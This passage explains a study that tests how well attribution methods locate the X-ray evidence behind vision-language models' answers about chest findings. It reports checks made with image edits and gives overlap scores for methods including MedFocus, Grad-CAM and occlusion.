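Real photographs and scans don't come with a known explanation, and people's marks show only what *they* would use. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* therefore checks the marks against each model before using them in a test. The study takes X-rays on which experts have drawn boxes around findings, and asks six models whether each finding is present. It keeps an example only if it passes three checks:

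- The model answers correctly.
- The answer changes when RadEdit, an image editor for chest X-rays, removes the finding from the box.
- The answer stays the same when RadEdit alters the rest of the picture.

The edited picture is meant to look like an ordinary X-ray, without grey or blurred patches. Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions from one dataset, ImaGenome, correctly, but only 3.0% of them passed all three checks. For MedGemma-4B, a version trained on medical data, 57.9% were correct and 19.9% passed. These low pass rates don't prove that the other correct answers came from the wrong part of the picture. Every question is about a finding that the experts marked as present, so the right answer is always "yes", and a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will be correct but won't change its answer after the edit. RadEdit may also have failed to remove some findings completely.

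The study then compared 11 existing methods on the 1,880 examples in which the models answered directly. The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the area where the map and the experts' boxes overlap, as a percentage of the area covered by either.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
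| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

MedFocus, the study's own method, blacks out anatomical regions such as the heart or a lung and chooses the region, or pair of regions, whose removal lowers the probability of the answer most. Blacking out the chosen area had a much larger effect than blacking out another area of the same size, so size alone does not explain the choice. MedFocus takes its regions from ImaGenome, which may help explain why its lead is largest there. On VinDR-CXR, it was only 1.3 points ahead of occlusion, which slides a small black square over the image.

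These percentages depend heavily on how much of the image a method highlights. Gradient-weighted attention has the best ImaGenome result among the existing methods in the table, but its maps covered 99.9% of the experts' boxes mainly because they highlighted far too much of the image. The study turned each heatmap into boxes with a fixed cut-off. When the researchers instead used separate examples to choose the best cut-off for each method and model, the average result for integrated gradients doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%, and occlusion's rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. Both were still well below MedFocus's 37.9%.

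The study concludes that none of the existing methods reliably finds the evidence, but the edits show only that a model's output depended on something inside the box. The model may have used just part of the box, or areas outside it as well. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion highlighted lay inside the boxes, but the highlighting covered only 37% of the boxes' area. A faithful map would show the same pattern if a model recognised an enlarged heart by one edge.

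Attention rollout came second in the synergy test and last in this table. The two studies used different models, images and ways of turning scores into results, so neither ranking reliably predicts how a method will perform on a new model.
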